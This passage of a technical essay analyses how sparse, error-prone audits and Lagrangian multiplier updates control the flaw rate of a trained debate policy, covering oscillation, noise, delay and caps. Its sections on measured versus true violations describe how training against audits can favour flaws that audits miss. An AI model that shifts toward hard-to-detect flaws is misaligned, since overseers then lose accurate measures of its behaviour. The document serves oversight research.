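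In practice, the trainer has to estimate s and f from transcripts whose true status is known. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how errors in these estimates carry over to the corrected rate. With violations as the event of interest, the variance is approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − f)²

where m is the measured rate, n₀ the number of sound transcripts used to estimate f, and n₁ the number of flawed ones used to estimate s. When violations are rare, p² is tiny and errors in f matter most. The review classifier's false-positive rate came from three mistakes in 94 examples. With that little calibration, the corrected violation rate would have a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points even after an unlimited number of audits. To show that f is below 1%, the trainer would need about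 300 sound transcripts that all pass, by the rule of three again.

Even a very small false-positive rate matters when a judge checks many responses. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, then after 10,000 tries at each request it would have flagged at least one harmless response for 63% of requests. The increases that Angell and colleagues found can therefore be trusted only if their judge makes almost no such mistakes. The smallest increase, to 18% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, suggests that false alarms were much rarer than one in 10,000 on most requests to that model.

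Low sensitivity is harder to notice because it makes the results look good. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial with no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an automated quality check in a deployed system for taking food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. When sensitivity is zero, no correction can recover the true rate, because the measured rate is the same however many defects there are.

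The check missed defects partly because it never used the AI judge's notes. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. A trainer could find such a fault by planting known flaws in some transcripts and seeing whether the audits report them. The human reviewers also found that the system missed more defects when spotting them required comparing several turns of a conversation. This is one company's system, but an audit of a debate would similarly have to compare many steps to find a flaw hidden across them.

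### Measured and true violations

Planted flaws measure sensitivity only to similar flaws, and training can change which flaws the debater produces. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased when the proportion of correct answers changes, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Training against audits can change those error rates. A penalty on caught flaws lowers the measured violation rate, but it can do so by stopping violations or by making them harder to find.

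The second effect can occur even if the debater plans nothing. Suppose there are two kinds of flaw, and audits catch 90% of the first and 30% of the second. The average penalty is then 0.9λ for a violation of the first kind and 0.3λ for one of the second. If the rewards for both kinds follow the square-root curve from the earlier example, their rates settle at values proportional to 1/0.9² and 1/0.3², so the flaws that are harder to find become nine times as common as the others.

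When the measured rate reaches 1%, the first kind of violation appears in 0.28% of debates and the second in 2.5%, for a true total of about 2.8%. A trainer who had calibrated the audits on equal numbers of both kinds would estimate a sensitivity of 60% and a true rate of 1.67%, but the actual sensitivity would have fallen to 36%.

Kenton and colleagues could tell when the judge's scores diverged from the true accuracy because they had an answer key. Without one, the trainer has to recheck some of the transcripts that passed an audit, using a slower and more reliable method. In the example with two kinds of flaw, about 1.8% of the passed transcripts contain a flaw the audit missed, so finding 25 of them would take about 1,400 rechecks.

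## Why the multiplier oscillates even when costs are measured exactly

If the trainer audited every debate and every verdict were correct, the measured rate would equal the violation rate p, but the multiplier λ could still rise too far, fall too far and rise again. These swings happen because the policy takes time to respond to λ, while the basic update rule keeps raising λ for as long as violations are above the budget, even when λ is already high enough.

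### A model with two equations

Let x be the violation rate minus the budget, p − d. Near the optimum, two equations describe the training loop approximately:

x′ = −ax − b(λ − λ*)

λ′ = ηx

The prime means the change per update. In the first equation, b is how strongly the policy responds to λ, so a multiplier above λ* pushes violations down. The term −ax brings the violation rate back to the budget when λ equals λ*. The second equation is the basic rule without its lower limit of zero.

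Differentiating the first equation gives x″ = −ax′ − bλ′, and replacing λ′ with ηx gives

x″ + ax′ + ηbx = 0

The same equation describes a weight on a spring, with a as the friction and ηb as the stiffness of the spring. Its solutions are combinations of exponentials eʳᵗ, where

r = (−a ± √(a² − 4ηb)) / 2

If a² is above 4ηb, both values of r are negative real numbers and the violation rate settles at the budget without oscillating. If a² is below 4ηb, the square root is imaginary, so the rate oscillates around the budget with a period of 2π/√(ηb − a²/4) updates. Friction damps these oscillations, multiplying their amplitude by e^(−a/2) at each update.

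In the debate example, the violation rate for a fixed multiplier is 25/λ². Raising λ from 50 to 51 eventually lowers the rate by about 0.04 percentage points, so a is about 2,500 times b. If the policy closes 5% of the gap to its resting point at each update, then a = 0.05 and b = 0.00002, and violations oscillate when η is above about 31.

With η = 500, a cycle lasts about 65 updates. When violations rise above the 1% budget, λ climbs, and it keeps climbing until they fall back to 1%. λ is then at its peak, even though the policy needs no more correction, so violations drop below the budget and λ starts to fall. By the time violations climb back to 1%, λ is at its lowest and too weak to hold them there, so they overshoot again. With little damping, each peak in λ comes a quarter of a cycle after a peak in violations. Here the delay is about 19 updates, slightly more than a quarter.

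Stooke and colleagues point out that the basic rule is what control engineers call integral control, which responds to the accumulated error rather than the current error. Ignoring the floor at zero, λ equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past gaps between the violation rate and the budget. For λ to rise by 10, the gaps must add up to 10/η. At 1,000 debates per update, that means 2,000 flawed debates beyond the budget when η = 5, or 20 when η = 500, after subtracting any later shortfall.

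*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) describes the same cycle outside reinforcement learning. A long period of violation leaves a large multiplier, which then enforces the constraint beyond the required level. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues saw this overshoot when training image classifiers under a limit on the number of active parameters.

### Where the friction comes from

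Platt and Barr derived the general version of the spring equation in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988). They wanted neural networks that met constraints exactly. Ordinary gradient descent on both the network and the multiplier fails because it can lower the objective forever by sending the multiplier to infinity, so they reversed the sign of the multiplier's update. This gives the rule that trainers use today.

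With many parameters, the friction a becomes a matrix,

A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

where f is the quantity to minimise, g is the constraint, and ∇² stands for the matrix of second derivatives. Platt and Barr's proof follows the energy of the system, as in mechanics. The kinetic part depends on how fast the parameters are moving and the potential part is g²/2, which is zero only when the network meets the constraint. If A is positive definite, meaning that it resists movement in every direction, friction drains the energy. The system then settles on the constraint, provided that it does not run off to infinity. They also found that multiplying the constraint by a larger and larger constant first sets off damped oscillation and then makes it faster. In the two-equation model, this is equivalent to a stiffer spring.

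In the debate example, f is the negative of the reward. The violation rate adds no curvature, so all the friction comes from the curvature of the reward, which rises less with each additional flaw. If every flaw earned exactly 5 points, there would be no friction, the equation would reduce to x″ = −ηbx, and the swings would continue forever at the same size. Platt and Barr saw undamped oscillation when recovering a grid of zeros and ones from a noisy signal, a task with a linear objective.

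Real updates are discrete, which can make the oscillations grow. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* analyzes an undamped case in which the primal and dual variables update simultaneously, each using the other's previous value. Every update multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²σ²), where α is the step size and σ is the strength of the coupling. With ασ = 0.1, a cycle takes about 63 updates, and the oscillations grow by 37% over that cycle.

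The order of the updates affects whether the swings grow. Sohrabi and colleagues cite a proof that the swings stay bounded in such problems if the two sides update alternately, each using the other's latest value. The trainer in the debate example does this, since the policy step uses the new λ. With the values of a and b above, the swings would grow under simultaneous updates once η passed 2,500, but would still shrink under alternating updates.

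### All-or-nothing responses

The lack of damping is easiest to see when the policy and the multiplier each respond perfectly to the other. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ask which multiplier between zero and a maximum λ_max minimises the Lagrangian for a fixed policy. The answer is zero if the policy is under budget and λ_max if it is over, however small the difference. Measuring costs exactly does not make this response more gradual, because the Lagrangian is linear in λ.

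If reward is also linear in the violation rate, the best policy jumps between extremes in the same way. In the earlier example, every flaw earned 5 points, so the best policy flipped from all flaws to none at λ = 5. If the trainer always switched to the exact best multiplier, the multiplier would alternate between 0 and λ_max, and the policy would alternate between all flaws and none.

Gradient steps change λ more gently, but the policy still does not settle. Suppose the trainer fully optimises the policy after each change in λ. An update in which every debate is flawed raises λ by 0.99η, and an update with no flaws lowers it by 0.01η. The policy therefore has flaws in every debate in about one update out of 100 and none in the other 99, so the violation rate averages 1% although no single policy has a rate near 1%.

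Language-model training usually penalizes KL divergence from the starting model, which somewhat limits how far the policy moves. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy's odds of a flaw are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^((5 − λ)/β). The table shows what happens if λ is slightly too low and the starting model has flaws in 20% of debates.

| KL penalty β | λ* for a 1% budget | Violation rate if λ is 0.5 too low |
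|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 60% |

A strong KL penalty turns the flip into a gradual response but also limits how much the model can learn, while a weak one leaves the flip almost as abrupt as before.

### Larger steps in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues tested the basic rule on robots in Safety Gym and saw oscillation, or an overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the environments. For a four-legged robot that had to press buttons, with a multiplier step size of 0.01, both cost and reward oscillated at every cost limit they tried (50, 100, 150 and 200 per episode). In a run with a limit of 200, λ lagged behind the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as in the model.

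They then tried a wide range of step sizes on four tasks, with four runs per setting. The tasks were pressing buttons with a four-legged robot (cost limit 200), moving the same robot to goals (limit 50), moving a simple point-like robot to goals (limit 25), and pressing buttons with a car (limit 50). When the four-legged robot moved to goals, larger steps made the swings in cost smaller and faster until they disappeared. The largest steps also reduced the reward.

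To find out why, Stooke and colleagues compared step sizes of 0.001 and 0.1 on the button task. The larger step kept the cost under close control, but the robot earned less reward in the long run. Over the first 500 updates, the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), kept jumping between 0, where the robot learned only to earn reward, and 1, where it learned only to avoid cost.

The two-equation model reproduces both effects. The table shows its response to two disturbances in the debate example. In the first, λ* suddenly rises by 10, as it might when the debater gets better at hiding flaws. In the second, λ is correct but a policy update happens to raise the violation rate by half a percentage point.

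| Step size η | Length of a cycle | Peak excess violations after λ* rises by 10 | Peak error in λ after violations rise by half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no cycle | 0.36 points | 0.5 |
| 31 | no cycle | 0.29 points | 2.3 |
| 125 | 145 updates | 0.22 points | 7 |
| 500 | 65 updates | 0.14 points | 18 |
| 2,000 | 32 updates | 0.08 points | 42 |

When λ* rises, a larger step size η raises λ sooner, so violations have less time to grow. Once the friction is small compared with the stiffness, the peak violation falls roughly in proportion to 1/√η. If the swings in the robot experiments kept shrinking this way as η increased, they would eventually be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between batches.

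But a large step also turns every small disturbance in the violation rate into a large swing in λ, and the size of the swing grows roughly in proportion to √η. At η = 2,000, a rise of one full point in the violation rate would take λ from 50 to about 133, and the next swing would take it down to zero, where the basic rule stops it from going negative. λ then starts its next climb from a higher point than the accumulated gaps imply. As a result, the violation rate averages less than the budget over a long run, and the policy gives up reward that the constraint would have allowed.

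The model describes a policy near its optimum, so it leaves out another drawback of oscillation that Stooke and colleagues suggest. Their robots were still learning to walk, and they learned little about the task from updates devoted almost entirely to avoiding cost. With a steadier multiplier, they could learn from reward at every update.

The model also implies that the swings after each disturbance halve about every 28 updates when a = 0.05. But Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation continue throughout training. A likely reason is that λ* keeps moving. They note that the pressure reward puts on cost can change as the robot learns.

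These experiments did not measure cost exactly. Each batch contained about 13,000 steps, equivalent to 13 episodes, so random variation between episodes probably contributed to the sharp changes in λ at the largest step size. That variation can't easily explain slow, regular swings with a consistent delay between cost and multiplier.

### Other evidence of oscillation

In more recent experiments, Yu and colleagues trained simulated robots to run under a speed limit, with a cost limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian's final average cost was within the limit, at 22.5 for a four-legged robot and 13.5 for a two-legged one. But in logs of complete training runs, its cost was above the limit in 38.7% of updates for the four-legged robot and 41.7% for the two-legged one. Those percentages include any initial overshoot as well as later swings.

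The basic rule also oscillated during training on four navigation tasks in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), an early version of their comparison of fixed and adaptive weights. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the instability a broadly recognised problem even with a single multiplier. It argues that the problem gets worse when a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state.

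The evidence from language models is weaker. In the 20-step run by Du and colleagues, λ rose and then fell, so it may have been starting to cycle or about to settle. The run ended too soon to show whether λ would have overshot in the other direction.

### Convergence with a slow multiplier

The standard convergence proofs avoid oscillation by updating the multiplier much more slowly than the policy. Vivek Borkar's 2005 proof for constrained reinforcement learning does this, as does *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018). Both step sizes shrink during training, but the multiplier's shrinks faster. Eventually λ barely changes in the time the policy needs to adapt to it, so the policy stays close to the best response to the current λ.

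In the two-equation model, a policy that has fully adapted has x′ = 0, which means x = −(b/a)(λ − λ*). Putting this into the second equation gives

λ′ = −(ηb/a)(λ − λ*)

The multiplier now closes a fraction ηb/a of its remaining gap to λ* at each update. It cannot oscillate because its equation has no second derivative.

The drawback is that λ adjusts slowly. With η = 5, it closes only 0.2% of the gap to λ* per update, so in 300 updates, the length of Safe RLHF's first round, it would cover less than half the distance. Stooke and colleagues also conclude from the proofs that training may pass through many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. The proofs describe the limit of endless training, so they offer little assurance about a run of a few hundred updates.

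A trainer who knew a and b could choose η just below the point where oscillation begins, which is about 31 in the example. Errors would then shrink over tens of updates instead of hundreds. But a and b depend on the reward curve and on how quickly the policy learns, both of which can change during training.

### The average policy and the last policy

Other guarantees allow a faster multiplier but apply only to the average of all the policies visited during training. Adding up the basic rule over T updates shows why the average behaves well:

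average violation rate − d ≤ (final λ − starting λ) / (ηT)

If λ rises from 0 to 50 over 300 updates with η = 500, the average violation rate is at most 0.03 percentage points above the budget. This bound holds however much the rate swings. If half the policies have a violation rate of 0.5% and the other half 1.5%, the average meets a 1% budget exactly, but half the policies exceed it.

To deploy the average behaviour, the trainer would have to save every policy and pick one at random for each new debate. Averaging the networks' parameters would not work, because the resulting network does not generally behave like a mixture of the originals. In practice, a trainer deploys one checkpoint, usually the last, and its violation rate depends on where in the cycle training stopped. In the extreme case with 5 points per flaw, a trainer who stopped at a random update would have a 99% chance of deploying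 a policy that produces no flaws and a 1% chance of deploying one that produces a flaw in every debate.

Spoor and colleagues ask whether swings during training matter if the trainer can choose the best checkpoint afterwards. The swings may not matter with exact costs and a simulated robot, because the violation rate crosses the budget twice in every cycle and the trainer can keep a checkpoint from one of those crossings. This approach works less well if violations do harm during training, or if measuring each checkpoint takes thousands of audits.

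The last policy can still be good without a guarantee. In the two-equation model, it converges whenever there is some friction and the steps are small enough. Some algorithms guarantee convergence more generally. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, compared two of them with a standard method whose oscillation left its last policy in violation of the constraint. One adds regularisation, which damped the early swings. The other is optimistic, meaning it bases each update on a prediction of the next gradient, and it hardly oscillated. Its distance from the optimal policy shrank exponentially with a constant step size, and faster with a larger one. The multiplier therefore did not have to become ever slower, unlike in the two-timescale proofs.

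*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* extends the optimistic approach to language models. Its strongest result covers an idealised policy that can assign any probability to any response. In that case, the last policy converges to the optimum if rewards are bounded, some policy satisfies every constraint by a margin, and the starting model gives every response nonzero probability. For a real neural network, the guarantee is only that the last policy ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on how well the network can represent the best policy and on the statistical error in the training estimates.

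## How sparse audits make the multiplier swing and lag

When the trainer measures costs exactly, a small enough step size η prevents the multiplier λ from oscillating. With 20 audits per update, the measured rate is mostly noise, and a larger η lets that noise move λ further. A smaller η keeps λ steadier but slows its response when the debater finds a new way to gain from hidden flaws. How well any choice of η can balance steadiness and speed depends mainly on how many flaws the audits catch.

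### Swings and response time

Suppose the policy adapts to λ much faster than λ changes. Near the optimum, the violation rate then follows a straight line:

p ≈ d − k(λ − λ*)

Here k is the fall in the violation rate per unit of λ. In the debate example, λ* is 50 and k is 0.0004.

The measured rate is p plus a random error ε with standard deviation σ. Under the basic rule, the multiplier's distance from λ* after an update is

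(1 − ηk)(λ − λ*) + ηε

Each update removes a fraction ηk of the old error and adds a new random error. Without noise, the error would shrink to 37% of its size in about T = 1/(ηk) updates, the loop's response time.

With noise, λ never settles. If V is the variance of λ, one update removes about 2ηkV of it and adds η²σ². These amounts balance when V = ησ²/(2k). The true violation rate moves k times as much as λ, so its standard deviation is

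k√V = σ√(ηk/2) = σ/√(2T)

The loop therefore behaves like an average over about 2T updates.

With η = 40, the response time is 62 updates. An update that catches no flaws lowers λ by 0.4, and one that catches a single flaw raises it by 1.6. At a true rate of 1%, these changes cancel on average, but catches do not arrive evenly. There is a 13% chance that ten updates in a row catch nothing, which lowers λ by 4. Over time, λ fluctuates around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the true rate fluctuates around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

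Now suppose the debater gets better at hiding flaws and the true rate doubles to 2% at the current λ. In the straight-line model, λ has to climb by 25, so the gaps between the measured rate and the budget have to add up to 25/40, or 0.625. At 1,000 debates per update, about 625 extra flawed debates pass before the loop recovers. (With the curve from the example, λ has to climb by only 21, and the number is about 520.) The loop may also start late, because there is nearly a one-in-four chance that the first ten updates bring no more than two catches, the usual number at 1%, in which case λ does not rise at all.

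The table repeats the calculation for step sizes ten times smaller and ten times larger.

| Step size η | Response time | Standard deviation of λ | Standard deviation of the true rate | Extra flawed debates after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 updates | 1.6 | 0.06 points | 6,250 |
| 40 | 62 updates | 5 | 0.2 points | 625 |
| 400 | 6 updates | 16 | 0.63 points | 62 |

At η = 400, a clean update lowers λ by 4 and a single catch raises it by 16. Halving the swings quadruples both the response time and the number of extra flawed debates.

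On average, the swings reduce the reward from flaws only slightly, by about 0.5% at η = 40 and 5% at η = 400, compared with a steady violation rate of 1%. They matter more for the deployed policy, because at η = 400 training could easily stop when λ is 34 and the violation rate is 2.2%, or when λ is 66 and the rate is 0.6%.

### How many audits the loop needs

With n audits per update, the variance of the measured rate near the budget is about d/n. To keep the standard deviation of the true rate within a fraction r of the budget, the loop needs

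nT ≥ 1/(2r²d)

audits per response time. For r = 20% and d = 1%, this is 1,250 audits. At 20 per update they take 62 updates to collect, which is why the example used η = 40. A single estimate with the same relative error needs about twice as many audits, because the loop draws on roughly two response times of data.

When the policy is at its budget, those 1,250 audits catch 12.5 flaws on average. That number, 1/(2r²), is the same for every budget, so a tighter budget needs proportionally more audits. With a budget of 0.1%, the loop would need 12,500 audits per response time. That would take 625 updates, about twice the length of Safe RLHF's first round.

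The audit fraction q determines how much harm the lag does. If the trainer always chooses η to keep the swings within r, the number of extra flawed debates after the violation rate doubles is

1/(2r²q)

This is 625 when audits cover 2% of debates, 125 when they cover 10%, and 25 when they cover half. It doesn't depend on the budget or the batch size. At the same audit fraction, a larger batch makes the loop recover in fewer updates, but each update contains more debates.

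The best step size depends on how quickly the debater changes. Suppose that, at a fixed λ, the violation rate would rise by s at every update. The lag in the loop then keeps the rate sT above the budget, where T is the response time in updates. For rises of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.1 percentage points per update, the combined error from lag and noise is smallest at response times of about 37, 15 and 5 updates, or step sizes of about 70, 170 and 500. These minimum errors are 0.32, 0.50 and 0.86 points. They almost match the errors of the best moving averages for the same rates of drift, so using the audits to update a multiplier does not avoid the limits on estimating the violation rate. A trainer also has to choose the step size η before knowing how fast the debater will change.

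All these figures assume a policy that adapts instantly. In the earlier oscillation example, the policy closed 5% of its gap at each update, and violations oscillated when η was above about 31. A step size of 40 is just past that point, so violations overshoot only slightly. With this slower policy, the random swings in the true rate stay the same size, but λ has to move further to correct them, so the standard deviation of λ rises from 5 to 5.7 at η = 40 and from 16 to 32 at η = 400.

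A slow policy can therefore limit η more tightly than noise does. With a policy this slow, avoiding oscillation altogether requires a response time of at least 80 updates. Keeping the swings caused by noise within 20% requires 1,250/n updates, which is less than 80 once n, the number of debates audited per update, exceeds about 16. Auditing more debates than that would make the swings smaller, but under the basic rule it would not allow a faster loop without some oscillation.

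### Audits that arrive late

So far, every verdict has arrived before the next update, but a thorough audit may take much longer than an update. In the short experiment by Du and colleagues, 20 updates took less than an hour, an average of less than three minutes each. At that speed, a verdict that took a day would describe the policy from at least 480 updates earlier.

If verdicts arrive D updates late, the multiplier's correction depends on its error D updates ago:

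next error = current error − ηk × (error D updates ago)

λ can then keep rising long after it has passed λ*, because the verdicts still describe the period when it was too low. The loop is stable only if

ηk < 2 sin(π / (2(2D + 1)))

Giladi, Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, derived this limit for neural networks trained on outdated gradients, whose training follows the same equation near a minimum. To test it, they trained an image classifier for 10,000 passes over its data, then introduced a delay and looked for the largest learning rate at which the network stayed in the minimum it had found. That learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the delay, as the formula predicts.

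Delay makes the multiplier oscillate well before it makes it unstable. *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Staleness* (2024) gives the thresholds for a continuous version of the equation. If T is the response time, errors die away smoothly when the delay is below T/2.7, oscillate when it is between T/2.7 and 1.57T, and grow when it is longer. For the debate loop with η = 40, oscillation starts at a delay of about 23 updates and instability at about 98.

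Delay also amplifies the effect of noise, because the loop overcorrects random errors. The table assumes a policy that adapts at once.

| Delay in updates | Largest stable η | Standard deviation of the true rate at η = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.20 points |
| 20 | 192 | 0.24 points |
| 50 | 78 | 0.32 points |
| 80 | 49 | 0.53 points |
| 100 | 39 | grows without limit |

With a delay of 480 updates, η would have to stay below about 8 just to keep the loop stable. At that step size, the response time is more than 300 updates.

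The trainer could instead leave λ unchanged until the verdicts on the current policy arrive. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) finds that, for gradient descent without noise, stepping every round with delayed gradients is no better than taking one step and waiting for its result. If the same holds for the multiplier, the trainer loses little by waiting. The audits that accumulate in the meantime also make the next step less noisy. But waiting does not help the trainer notice a new kind of flaw sooner.

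### Why a moving average does not help much

When audits are rare, averaging the measured violation rate over recent updates before passing it to the multiplier smooths λ's movement from one update to the next but hardly reduces how far λ wanders over a long run. Safe RLHF averages its cost model's scores in the same way.

Averaging the measured rate over recent updates does little to steady λ, because λ already adds up all the past gaps. With η = 40, one caught flaw raises λ by 2, on top of the steady decline of 0.4 per update. If the trainer averages over the latest 25 updates, the same catch raises λ by 0.08 in each of 25 updates, which still adds up to 2. Averaging does cancel rapid changes in the measured rate, but those largely cancel in λ anyway. A chance run of catches over 50 or 100 updates passes through the average almost unchanged.

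In the continuous version of the model, the variance of λ is still exactly ησ²/(2k) with a moving average whose weights decay exponentially with age, however slowly they decay.

The average adds delay because it includes old audits. In the debate loop with η = 40, violations start to oscillate when the average's memory exceeds a quarter of the response time, or about 16 updates. The effect is worse with a fast multiplier and a slow policy. At η = 400, with a policy that closes 5% of its gap per update, a memory longer than about ten updates makes the loop unstable.

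Giladi and colleagues found a similar effect when they analyzed momentum. The version they studied replaces each gradient with an exponential moving average of past gradients. For a given delay, stronger momentum required a smaller learning rate. They recommend training without momentum when delays are large.

Under the basic rule, a trainer can reduce the slow wandering of λ only by lowering η or auditing more debates. An average can still be useful for displaying the violation rate or deciding when to stop training, since neither use affects λ.

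### A multiplier at zero or at a cap

The basic rule's floor at zero matters most when a policy would stay within its budget without any penalty. Suppose the policy produces flaws in 0.5% of debates on its own. The right multiplier is then zero, but audits still occasionally catch a flaw. With η = 40, each catch raises λ by 1.6 and each clean update lowers it by 0.4. The average λ is about 0.9, far below the 50 needed when the constraint binds. With η = 400, the average is about 9, which is a noticeable penalty on a policy that needs none.

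Under Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule, λ can recover very slowly after a long safe period. The basic rule with its floor at zero avoids this, because λ climbs at the same speed from zero as from anywhere else. If the violation rate rises to 2%, λ gains 0.4 per update on average.

A cap on λ limits the damage when the multiplier keeps growing. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) gave a simulated game character an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a feasible one. An ordinary multiplier with no upper limit kept growing until the critic's errors exploded and performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when they scaled the weights on reward and cost to add up to 1, as PPO-Lagrangian does. Unlike a cap on λ, this scaling doesn't limit the cost's weight relative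 to the reward's.

That makes a cap on λ risky when audits are rare, because λ must be able to fluctuate both above and below λ*. In the debate example, where λ* is 50, a cap of exactly 50 would let λ fall below λ* but not rise above it. With η = 40, λ would then average about 46, and the violation rate would average about 1.2%. The cap has to be several standard deviations above λ*, and a trainer who does not know λ* can only check whether λ keeps reaching the cap.

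### The average that survives the noise

Although noise keeps λ from settling, the earlier bound on the average violation rate still holds for the measured rate. The proof again adds up the updates to λ, and the floor at zero does not spoil it, because the floor can only make λ larger than the updates imply. Over T′ updates,

average measured rate ≤ d + (final λ − initial λ) / (ηT′)

The argument holds even without a good policy, an accurate model of how the policy responds, or random audits. With η = 40 and 300 updates, the measured rate averages at most 1.42% if λ starts at 0 and ends at 50, and at most 1.08% if λ starts at 50 and ends at 60.

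The argument doesn't hold when λ is capped, because λ can then be smaller than its old value plus the correction. Each amount the cap removes from λ raises the limit on the average.

The guarantee applies to the measured rate. If the trainer picks debates at random and the audits make no mistakes, the errors in the measured rate average out. Over 300 updates with 20 audits each, the average measured rate estimates the average true rate with a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points. If audits miss half the flaws, the true average can be twice the measured one.

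Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove a version of this result that also covers episodes finishing out of order. Their system runs episodes on W workers at once and updates the multiplier as each cost arrives. This can bias individual updates, because an episode that goes badly may end early. But over a whole run, the expected total error is at most 2(W − 1) times the largest possible cost of an episode.

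The same reasoning applies if auditors work on one transcript at a time and finish sooner when they find a flaw. With four auditors, the expected total error would be at most six flaws, or 0.1 percentage points over 6,000 audits.

A larger η tightens the guarantee on the average but makes individual policies swing more. Shmueli and Shperberg note that the result does not bound the number of episodes with violations or prove that training converges.

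The guarantee also gives no useful limit on the average cost if λ grows in proportion to the number of updates. Shmueli and Shperberg give an example with a budget of zero. An agent chooses between a safe action with no reward and an unsafe action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The policy learns from a cost model that predicts no cost for either action, so it always picks the unsafe one. The multiplier is updated using the real cost and rises by η each time, but the penalty is λ times the predicted cost of zero, so the policy never changes. The bound then guarantees only that the average cost is at most 1. The same would happen in the debate example if the trainer penalised debates using a cost model that could not recognise the flaws that audits found.

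Proving that λ stays bounded requires assuming that the policy responds to it. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) analyses average violations under a similar rule by assuming that each policy scores within a fixed distance of the best response to the current multiplier. If some policy stays safely within the budget, a near-best response to a very large λ must have few violations, so λ eventually falls again.

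### The same argument with missing labels

Researchers in conformal prediction use the same argument. Conformal prediction surrounds each forecast with an interval that should contain the true value at a chosen frequency, such as 90% of the time. One method uses a threshold c, and the interval contains every value whose distance from the forecast is at most c. After each forecast, the method updates the threshold:

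c ← c + γ(miss − α)

The miss term is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate, and γ is the step size. This update is the multiplier rule with misses in place of violations and α in place of the budget.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, extend the method to cases in which the true value appears only some of the time. Their application is a robot that learns from a person who corrects only some of its actions. If the chance of seeing the true value is o, their intermittent quantile tracking changes c only when the value appears, and then by

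(γ/o)(miss − α)

Dividing by o makes the expected change the same as with complete information. The basic rule with 20 audits in 1,000 debates has the same form. Each audited debate changes λ by the gap between its verdict and the budget, multiplied by η/1,000 and divided by the audit fraction of 2%.

For constant γ and o, Zhao and colleagues' bound over T′ forecasts is

|average miss rate − α| ≤ B/(γT′) + 1/(oT′)

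where B is the largest possible distance between a forecast and the truth. The last term is the price of missing labels. If only 2% of true values appear, it is 5 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 0.05 points after 100,000. Zhao and colleagues' proof averages over which labels happen to appear, so the guarantee concerns the expected miss rate rather than the rate in any single run. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, state it in this form. They also develop a method that uses prior knowledge of the errors, and its bound likewise loosens as the lowest chance of feedback falls.

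The guarantee for intervals is stronger than the one for λ because it bounds the miss rate from above and below and needs no assumption about the final value of the threshold c. Once c exceeds B, the interval contains every possible value, so misses stop immediately and c has to fall. λ has no known value above which violations stop at once, because its effect depends on a policy that needs time to learn and may not learn at all.

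Zhao and colleagues tested their method on series such as Amazon's share price, with the true price visible 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. At 10%, they compared the rule above with a version that doesn't divide by o. With a large step size, the two had similar coverage, but dividing by o made the intervals much wider. With smaller step sizes, the rule that divides by o kept coverage near the target and intervals tight. The same conflict between noise and lag appears here because dividing by 0.1 makes each correction ten times larger.

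### Evidence from training runs

Roy and colleagues describe the trade-off in a system whose constraints limit how often something happens, as in the debate example. Their game character had to reach a goal while spending at most 1% of its time in lava. They wanted to estimate these rates from the current policy, but their learning algorithm normally changes the policy after every step. Updating the multiplier just as often from fresh data would leave only one observation per update, while freezing the policy to collect a large batch would waste data. In preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures, they updated the multiplier very often from a large set of samples, many from earlier policies. The multiplier overshot significantly and had trouble settling, as expected from the analysis of delay.

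As a compromise, they updated the multiplier every 2,000 steps using the latest 2,000 steps, while the policy changed every 200. At a violation rate of 1%, 2,000 steps contain about 20 violations on average, compared with 0.2 in a batch of 20 audits. In a larger environment, they updated the multiplier at every step using the latest 5,000 steps, with a learning rate 600 times smaller. They don't explain the smaller learning rate, but one would expect it when successive updates reuse almost the same data.

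Shmueli and Shperberg provide evidence of lag in a method that trains the policy mostly in a learned simulator but updates the multiplier using the cost of one real episode at a time. In one task, two agents jointly controlled a running robot that incurred a cost whenever it exceeded a speed limit, and the cost limit was 5 per episode. Each update changed the multiplier by only 0.00004 times the difference between the episode's cost and the cost limit. By the end of training, the cost was still 3.6 times its limit.

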